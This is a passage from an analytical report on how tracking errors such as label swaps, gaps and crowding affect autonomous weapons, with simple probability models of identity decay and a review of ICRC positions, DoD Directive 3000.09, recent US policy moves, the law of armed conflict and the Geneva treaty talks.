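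| Swap probability each time | After 10 moments | After 30 | After 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 1% | 91% | 77% | 57% |
| 5% | 67% | 52% | 50% |

When a label has a 50% chance of being right, it doesn't help tell the two objects apart. In a larger group, the chance can fall below 50%. Suppose ten similar objects mingle and a swap is equally likely to move the label to any of the other nine. If the chance of a swap is 1% at each moment, the label has a 74% chance of being right after 30 moments, and that chance approaches 10% in the long run.

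The model assumes that ambiguous moments are independent and equally risky, but in real encounters they aren't. Sports and dance video provides some evidence of how often such moments occur. *ARC-SORT* (Adari, 2026) describes a camera tracker that flags a pair of tracks whenever swapping them would have fitted the detections almost as well. The tracker flagged 3 such episodes per clip in sport and 26 in group dance, counting everyone in the picture. Most lasted a single frame.

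The tracker then compared how each person looked before and after the crossing, and swapped the labels if the first decision seemed wrong. It did so 25 times in the sports clips, which contained 135 flagged close calls. Comparison with the true identities showed that 11 of these corrections were right and none were wrong, but in the other 14 cases people were too hidden to tell. So at least about 8% of the close calls went wrong at first. With p at 8%, a label is right 80% of the time after three close calls and 59% of the time after ten.

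In the dance clips, the same check confirmed 11 corrections, refuted 24 and was inconclusive on 53. Adari thinks the check is unreliable there, because one crossing follows another too quickly to separate before from after, and the tracker's overall score did improve. Either way, later evidence often doesn't establish who is who in a dense group.

Gaps disrupt tracking even more in some settings. In the football clips, 64% of identity switches followed a gap of more than 20 frames, and nearly all of those gaps occurred because players left the picture, typically for about four seconds. Predicted motion was useless over such gaps. Linking players by appearance alone worked much better, but the program did this after the clip had ended, and a weapon has to act while tracking is still under way.

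Biologists who film animals from drones also have trouble keeping track of which animal is which. In the data behind *Movement based social interactions with label uncertainty* (2026), an animal that observers can't confidently link to an earlier sighting gets a new label, so one animal may have several. An equivalent rule for a weapon would reset an object's identity to "unknown" whenever the object left view. A person or system would then need time to identify the object again, but the rule would stop an old label from passing to a new object.

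### What a fresh identification restores

Suppose the label has decayed to 77%, and a new check can tell the two objects apart correctly 95% of the time. If the check agrees with the label, the probability that the label is right rises to

0.77 × 0.95/(0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.05), or about 98.5%.

If it disagrees, the probability drops to 15%, which is a reason to stop. If it agrees, the probability starts to decay again at once, and one more ambiguous moment with a 1% risk lowers it from 98.5% to 97.5%.

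This arithmetic needs a check against evidence other than the position history, such as a radar image detailed enough to show the type of aircraft. The check also has to reach the right object, which the query from the Vincennes didn't.

A missing reply to an identification query restores much less confidence in a target's identity than a positive reply does. Suppose one aircraft in 100 near a battery is hostile, hostile aircraft never reply to a military query, and 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply because of a fault. Out of 10,000 aircraft, 100 hostile and 198 friendly ones would not reply, so about one in three silent aircraft would be hostile. Silence is therefore a poor reason to fire, though it does justify a closer look.

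A new identification also cannot undo what has already happened. *HIVE-ECIA* (2026) describes a camera tracker that uses sharper images to correct doubtful labels, but only in current and future outputs. A weapon's target therefore has to be checked before the last moment at which anyone can stop the weapon.

### Limits on time, density and area

If ambiguous moments arrive at random at an average rate r, the formula for decay becomes (1 + e^(−2prt))/2 after a time t. Setting a minimum acceptable probability q then gives the longest time that a system should rely on an identification:

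t = −ln(2q − 1)/(2pr).

The rate depends on how crowded the area is. An object moving at speed v relative to its neighbours sweeps out a strip of width 2d, where d is the distance at which the tracker may confuse two objects. With ρ neighbours per unit of area, close encounters arrive at a rate of

r = 2dvρ.

The table applies both formulas to two invented but plausible cases, an aircraft over open sea and a person in a street.

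| | Aircraft over open sea | Person in a street |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other objects | 1 per 1,000 km² | 1 per 100 m² |
| Distance at which confusion is possible | 200 m | 1 m |
| Relative speed | 300 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Average time between close encounters | 2.3 hours | 33 seconds |
| Time until the label is 99% reliable, if p = 1% | 2.3 hours | 34 seconds |
| Time until the label is 99% reliable, if p = 8% | 18 minutes | 4 seconds |

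In both cases the probability that the label is correct starts at 100% and falls to 99% by the time shown. Doubling the density halves the permitted time, so a time limit only makes sense together with a density limit. A sharper sensor helps by reducing both d and p.

A larger search area also adds risk when the weapon chooses its own target, because every object its sensors examine is another chance of a wrong match. If the software mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a target, a search that meets 10 such objects has a 1% chance of at least one mistake. With 100 objects the chance is 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. The number of objects grows with both the area and the length of the search, so limiting only one of them is a weak safeguard. The ICRC asks for combined limits on duration, geographical scope and number of strikes, and for use only where civilians are absent.

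### Limits on the type of target

A good track supports an engagement only if the object will still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. A hotel or a lorry is a lawful target only while armed forces use it, and that use can end between the weapon's activation and its strike. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, military radars, tanks and missiles. In its comparison, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to respond to a submarine's signature, but fleeing civilians could easily trigger one set to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over.

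People are the hardest case because a soldier who is a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands, whose movements may look much like those of a soldier about to shoulder the weapon and shoot. Even if a tracker followed the surrendering soldier perfectly, its output would not show the change in legal status.

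### Holding fire and stopping a weapon

A rule for holding fire needs a threshold. Let W be the harm of striking the wrong object and M the harm of failing to stop the right one. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if (1 − q)W is less than qM, so the label has to be right with probability

q > W/(W + M).

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as failing to strike a real target, the threshold for firing is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. The threshold is lower for a ship under missile attack, because people aboard will probably die if nobody fires. Waiting usually does little harm when the target is a parked vehicle, so the threshold is high.

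The formula is at best a minimum requirement. The ICRC insists that judging who is a civilian can't be reduced to a number, and the formula also needs a reliable probability. A filter's covariance isn't a reliable basis for it, because it stays small after the track swaps to another object. A better rule would also account for the time since the last identification, any close encounters with other objects since then, and any period without detections.

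Adari's tracker offers one way to do part of this. It keeps a flagged pair under review for 30 frames after the last ambiguity, about 1.2 seconds of video, and a weapon could hold fire on both objects during that time. But Adari also found that using the filter's covariance as a strict veto on matches raised identity switches from 512 to 1,127, because it rejected correct matches. So when uncertainty is higher, the tracker should accept looser matches, even though the threshold for firing should be higher.

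If the doubt arises after launch, only an abort can help, and only if there is time for it. Suppose a supervisor needs three seconds to notice a problem and five to decide, and the command takes one second to arrive. An abort would then come too late for any problem that arises in the last nine seconds before impact. A car at 50 km/h covers 125 metres in nine seconds, so the supervisor would have to watch the roads leading to the target as well as the target.

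Civil standards for industrial robots, autopilots and driverless cars already set strict requirements for supervision and deactivation, or for a fail-safe state (ICRC, 2019). The 2026 paper recommends that users be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, and that a weapon without this feature destroy or neutralise itself. A weapon that loses its link should therefore stop. The time to intervene can be short, as when a drone vessel in a US Navy test escaped control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*).

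No abort helps against an error that nobody can see, such as a swap between two similar vehicles.

### The case for automatic engagement

Defenders of automatic engagement argue first that crews have too little time to decide. A missile first detected 25 kilometres away arrives in 83 seconds at 300 m/s and in 28 seconds at 900 m/s. A radar that scans every four seconds needs at least eight seconds to collect three detections, which leaves about 20 seconds against the faster missile. If six arrive together, a crew deciding on them one by one has about three seconds for each. A radio check by a controller takes perhaps half a minute, which is too long.

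The tracking evidence supports this argument better than any other for autonomy. Such a short engagement leaves little time for labels to decay, and the system can identify the target largely by its speed. An airliner cruises at about 234 m/s, and even the loose filter's velocity error of 17 m/s is far too small to make it look like a target flying at 900 m/s. The argument is weaker for slower targets, since a fighter can fly as fast as a missile travelling at 300 m/s.

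A second argument is that people make terrible mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, but wants it to inform the person who decides, not replace them.

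An automatic system using only the Vincennes's data might have spared the airliner, but removing the Patriot crew would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had misclassified it. Automation removes the errors people make under stress or by misreading data, but it also leaves one less chance to correct a misclassification.

Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), favours regulation but lists other military attractions in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*: greater reach, persistence, fewer people at the front, and operation without a constant communication link. Operating without a link fits the tracking evidence badly, because the weapon can't receive a fresh identification from outside or an order to stop. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that in June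 2026 a Ukrainian developer said ten drones cut off from their link had identified and attacked targets with onboard software, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. No operator could have corrected a mistake once the link was gone.

### The objections

The Red Cross's main objection is that the user of an autonomous weapon can't know who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict and explain. It wants limits on all others.

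The evidence about tracking mostly supports what the ICRC says about unpredictability in long searches over wide or crowded areas. But one of its reasons for doubting that a commander could foresee the effects of a complex swarm goes too far. The ICRC objects that the swarm's performance can only be stated as probabilities tied to expected conditions, which is true of every tracker, including those in the ship-defence guns that it treats as existing practice. A more useful test is whether the probabilities come from trials in conditions like those of use. Ayeza Areej adds in Homeland Security Newswire that certification describes a system at one point in time, so it may lose its value for a weapon that keeps learning after deployment.

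The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes weapons for which a person chooses the target and the machine only locks on and follows it. But if the track swaps to another object on the way, the weapon strikes something nobody chose. The ICRC objects to that outcome when it happens by design, so limits on density and on time since identification make sense for these weapons too.

Error is only part of the objection to targeting people with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the erosion of accountability. Hehir, of the Future of Life Institute, argues that autonomous weapons can't tell a combatant from a child or recognise surrender, and that governments and terrorists could use better ones to hunt particular people or groups. A perfect tracker would make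 that danger worse. Evidence about track loss and swaps can therefore strengthen the case against these weapons, but better trackers would leave some of the objections unanswered.

### Bounded autonomy

Others would allow autonomy within limits that people set and supervise. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (SIPRI and the ICRC, 2020) proposed controls on the weapon (such as its types of target), on the environment of use, and on how people supervise the weapon and intervene. Its starting point was that the user "does not know or choose the specific target". *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, stated that these kinds of control were widely seen as imposing practical limits.

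Militaries already work this way in some cases. The ICRC reports that most existing autonomous weapons attack missiles, radars or warships, usually away from civilians, and that almost all have a human supervisor. For its account of ship-defence guns and similar systems that a person watches and can stop, it cites a 2015 working paper by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank.

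Supporters of human control disagree about how much people can settle in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) thought a Dutch approach that places human control at the planning stage was deeply problematic once the weapon is active among civilians. They also doubted that a single rule could fit both missile defence and a search for targets in a town. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* is stricter, arguing that earlier human input can't substitute for control during use and that weapons may have to run at human speed. That standard would amount to a ban on defence against a missile 28 seconds away, though in a town it would often be only a small disadvantage.

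Restricting the environment lowers the rate of ambiguous encounters, and restricting the target type removes the cases in which a target's status changes faster than anyone can check. Supervision is much weaker against tracking errors, because operators mostly see the same wrong track as the computer. It helps most when operators have their own information and enough time to use it before it is too late to abort. A proposal that sets loose limits on area and traffic and relies mainly on a person watching a screen is therefore relying on the weaker control.

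### A ship at sea and a street in a town

Defending a ship against missiles is the favourable case for autonomous engagement. Detections become more frequent and more precise as the object approaches the ship. Few other objects are nearby, the object's speed may rule out a civil aircraft, and the engagement is over within a minute or two. Waiting can be fatal, which justifies a lower threshold for firing than in other settings.

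Nearly all of this is reversed when a system follows a person or vehicle through a town. Buildings repeatedly hide the target. A person who can move at 3 m/s and disappears for ten seconds could be anywhere within 30 metres, an area of about 2,800 square metres. At one person per 100 square metres, that area would hold about 28 other people. A car at 50 km/h could be 140 metres away in the same time, perhaps on another street among cars of the same model. Meanwhile, the target may become a protected person, bystanders come and go, and the attacker usually loses little by waiting.

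The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia shows that even a good lock on a stationary target would not be enough to justify an engagement in a town. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays New York Times reporting, operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, and its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target at the end of the flight. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it, killing three civilians. Investigators found no antenna for remote control, so apparently nobody could have called off the strike.

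Ramos suggests that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. However, both can contain civil or friendly aircraft. Airliners fly in structured airspace, and the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were both at sea when they shot down the wrong aircraft. A rule permitting automatic engagement for "ship defence" would have covered both ships, unless it also switched off automatic engagement whenever civil or friendly aircraft were within range. That restriction would slow the defence in the waters where ships come under attack.

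## What do current rules demand of tracking before a weapon engages?

Rules on weapons rarely mention tracking, so readers have to infer what a tracker must be able to do from the duties the rules set for commanders, designers and testers.

One of the most detailed public sets of rules is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

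### Testing, time limits and the duty to stop

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, ran the Pentagon office that handles requests under the directive. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that American diplomats explained in 2016 why the directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined: the right level depends on where the weapon operates.

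The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. For a tracker, those conditions should include decoys, heavy traffic and turns that its motion model doesn't predict. On a strict reading, good average performance over scripted flights would not be enough. But the directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and officials decide what is acceptable.

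Testers must also repeat tests after software changes, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. Surroundings matter a great deal for tracking. In the earlier examples, a label stayed reliable for hours over open sea but for about half a minute in a street.

A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. These limits help against tracking errors because they rely on a clock and a navigation system, which keep working when the tracker is wrong. With a ten-minute limit, for example, a weapon following the wrong lorry will still stop after ten minutes.

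The commander sets that limit, though, and can easily make it too long for the tracker. In the street example, the label is right 85% of the time after ten minutes and 56% after an hour. A one-hour limit would comply with this rule, although the separate duty to use the weapon with appropriate care might still forbid it.

The directive does not explicitly require a weapon to stop when it loses its track or when its identification of the target is out of date. But the limits cover "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", and a commander could use that phrase to set a maximum traffic density or a maximum time since the last identification. A weapon can request help from its operator only while it has a working link, and without one it has to end the engagement.

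Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status" from a display that trained people can readily understand. It is unclear whether a display meets this requirement if a target's symbol looks the same an hour after identification as it did a minute after. The display could accurately show that the weapon is working and following its target even if that target is the wrong one.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised systems that engage equipment to defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. Exempt systems must still pass tests and a legal review. The exemption for ship defence applies whether or not airliners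 are within range, so it has the same weakness as the general permission for "ship defence" in the previous section.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

### The track as carrier of the operator's choice

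The directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can do so itself, whereas a semi-autonomous one is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may track and identify a target, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator selects it.

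That distinction holds only while the weapon keeps tracking the selected target. The directive doesn't mention track swaps, so this is an inference from its definitions. Suppose an operator selects one lorry, the weapon locks on, and the track swaps to a similar lorry during the flight. The weapon then strikes a lorry that no person selected. Its data association step made the selection, so the weapon has in effect acted as an autonomous weapon, with no sign of the swap to the operator or in the software.

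The weapon would still be classed as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The strike would count as an unintended engagement if it were discovered. The weapon would also not have gone through the senior review, which covers only weapons intended to select targets on their own.

The risk is greatest when a weapon loses contact with its operator. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after the data link failed. After that, only the tracking system kept the weapon on the target the operator had chosen.

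The directive also counts "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target with their own sensor after launch, as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. It sets no minimum for that probability, which can be low. Suppose a lorry can drive at 50 km/h in any direction, and the sensor must search everywhere it could have gone since the last detection. The table shows the chance that no similar lorry is in that area, if others are scattered at random.

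| Time since last detection | Area to search | One similar lorry per 10 km² | One per km² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 s | 0.24 km² | 98% | 78% |
| 60 s | 2.2 km² | 80% | 11% |
| 120 s | 8.7 km² | 42% | under 0.1% |

Real lorries keep to roads, which makes the area smaller but the traffic in it denser. Either way, a procedure that works for a 20-second gap can be nearly useless for a two-minute one.

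Groups of targets raise the same problem on a larger scale. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

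A tank moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Unless something tracked each tank in the meantime, the drones could recognise only the model. They would then be searching for a type of target, which the directive's wording excludes from the semi-autonomous category. That seems the better reading, though the Pentagon has not published an answer.

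### The overdue update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the update and requires a review of the directive every year. It directs the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also requires systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them when necessary. A weapon whose track can switch to another object without anyone noticing would not meet that definition, at least in crowded places.

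Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the 90-day deadline a week later. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, can be stopped and resist manipulation. He warned that weaker safeguards risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might deliberately trigger such an incident in a hastily fielded system to get the host country to restrict American bases.

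Outsiders can't easily judge how much protection the directive gives now. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through its reviews. For an October 2026 report on military AI more generally, GAO surveyed officials on 10 projects, including tools that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But monitoring is how a service would learn that a tracker swaps targets more often in use than in tests.

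Other rules have changed in the meantime. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone systems, which have to track small objects among birds and friendly drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main provisions:

- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
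- Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.
- Approvers are to reuse other services' test results when commanders face the same threat.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers are to give interim approval while the paperwork continues.

Reusing test results saves time and is probably safe for a system's wiring or explosives. A tracker's performance, however, depends on its surroundings as well as the threat. The same drone is much easier to follow over an empty desert than beside a busy airport, so a desert test is a poor guide to how often track swaps or false tracks will occur at the airport. Approvers would avoid relying on such results if they treated a new location as a material change.

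The pressure for speed is likely to grow. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline by which a new Autonomous Warfare Command should be able to begin operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes milestones for the command's leadership, its legal powers and careers in robotics, but none for testing.

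### When software proposes the target

American targeting doctrine changed in April 2026. The Pentagon did not release the document, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an account by Bloomberg reporters who read it. Under current practice, a human initiates each action (a "human in the loop"). A new chapter on the future of targeting describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter notes serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any guidelines.

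The Joint Staff said the revision resulted from a multi-year process and pointed to its new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is compatible with the chapter if the official meant the present and the chapter concerns the future. The official presumably also didn't count older automatic guns that defend ships, which can engage incoming missiles without a separate human decision.

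The reply addresses who decides, but not how good the information is. The crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003 were in the loop, and they approved the engagements based on wrong labels. If software starts the process and people only monitor it, they are probably even less likely to catch a wrong label, because people in the monitoring experiments described earlier missed more failures when the automation was consistently reliable.

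Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that merges tracks from several radars, labels them and passes them to a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This makes sense from a tracking standpoint, because if the software gives an airliner's label to a fighter, or the reverse, the missile can work perfectly and still hit the wrong aircraft.

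*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's bill emphasises human judgement and responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Neither bill was law when these reports appeared.

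### Doubt under the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, whatever its level of autonomy. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and on military objects. The rules on precautions require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools.

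The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties of distinction and feasible precautions. A 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military targets.

None of these rules mentions tracks, so applying them takes some inference. The simplest case is a coasting track, where the attacker can see from the mark on the symbol that no sensor currently supports the track, so the duty to verify applies again. How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. A crew with 20 seconds before a missile hits may be unable to check anything further, whereas a crew watching a parked vehicle can usually wait for another sensor. The same gap in a track could therefore make the second crew's attack unlawful but not the first's.

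A missing identification reply is not strong enough evidence to remove the doubt by itself, but it might be when combined with a speed of 900 m/s.

A track swap is a harder case because it creates no doubt at the time, and the duty to cancel an attack applies only once the error becomes apparent. The law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided, and that includes test results. If trials have shown that a label is right only 85% of the time after ten minutes in a crowded street, a commander who relies on it after ten minutes can't easily claim to have had no reason for doubt. A military that never measures the swap rate would leave its commanders without this warning, which is a good argument for treating the measurement as part of the duty to verify.

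If an autonomous weapon has no link, no person can notice doubt about the target and cancel the attack. Whoever activates it has to take the precautions in advance, either by limiting time, area and traffic so that a wrong label is unlikely, or by using a weapon that can detect when a target's identity is in doubt and stop. Software can recognise a long gap in detections and stop the attack, but it cannot recognise that two objects' labels have been swapped unless it has some evidence of identity besides position.

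### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss new rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members first took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and later set up a group of governmental experts. The United Nations hoped for a binding instrument by 2026. That goal was not met, according to Just Security partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The expert group's elements for a possible instrument date from September 2026, and on 21 November the talks received a new two-year mandate.

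The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few states can hold up a text that most support. The United States has long maintained that existing law is adequate and has preferred non-binding commitments to a new treaty. Russia has also held that existing law is enough and has opposed a binding instrument. Supporters of a treaty, who include Austria and many states in Latin America and Africa, generally want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross's proposals, described in the previous section, are similar.

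If existing law is enough, protection against tracking errors depends on how commanders apply general duties, such as verification, to a particular track. Treaty supporters favour limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, which would restrain it even when its tracker is wrong and nobody knows it.

If a treaty adopted the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, which leaves out weapons that follow a target chosen by a person, its limits would not cover a weapon whose track swapped to another object on the way. Negotiators could close this gap by applying the limits on time and traffic to any weapon that continues without a link to its operator.

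### Why there is no number

Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum rate of lost or swapped tracks. It tasks the Pentagon's research and engineering office with overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the office does not appear to have published any. Figures might also come from NSPM-11, which ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI by 3 October 2026. The numbers in the recent Pentagon memos are deadlines for officials.

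Tracking standards can be specific. EUROCONTROL's specification for civil aviation, for example, limits position errors, long gaps and wrong identities. Arms law has set reliability figures too, though not for tracking. A 1996 protocol to the convention that governs the Geneva talks requires that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that disables them, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The United States and Russia are both parties.

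A manufacturer can check the mine figure by laying mines and waiting. By the three-over-n rule, about 3,000 mines without a failure would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. A tracker has no single failure rate to check this way. A limit of one swap per 1,000 engagements would mean little unless the rule also fixed the density of traffic, the time since the last identification and how the targets move. The first two are easy enough to specify. Civil evaluators can record how ordinary flights move, but a military tester has to guess what an enemy will do after learning how the tracker works.
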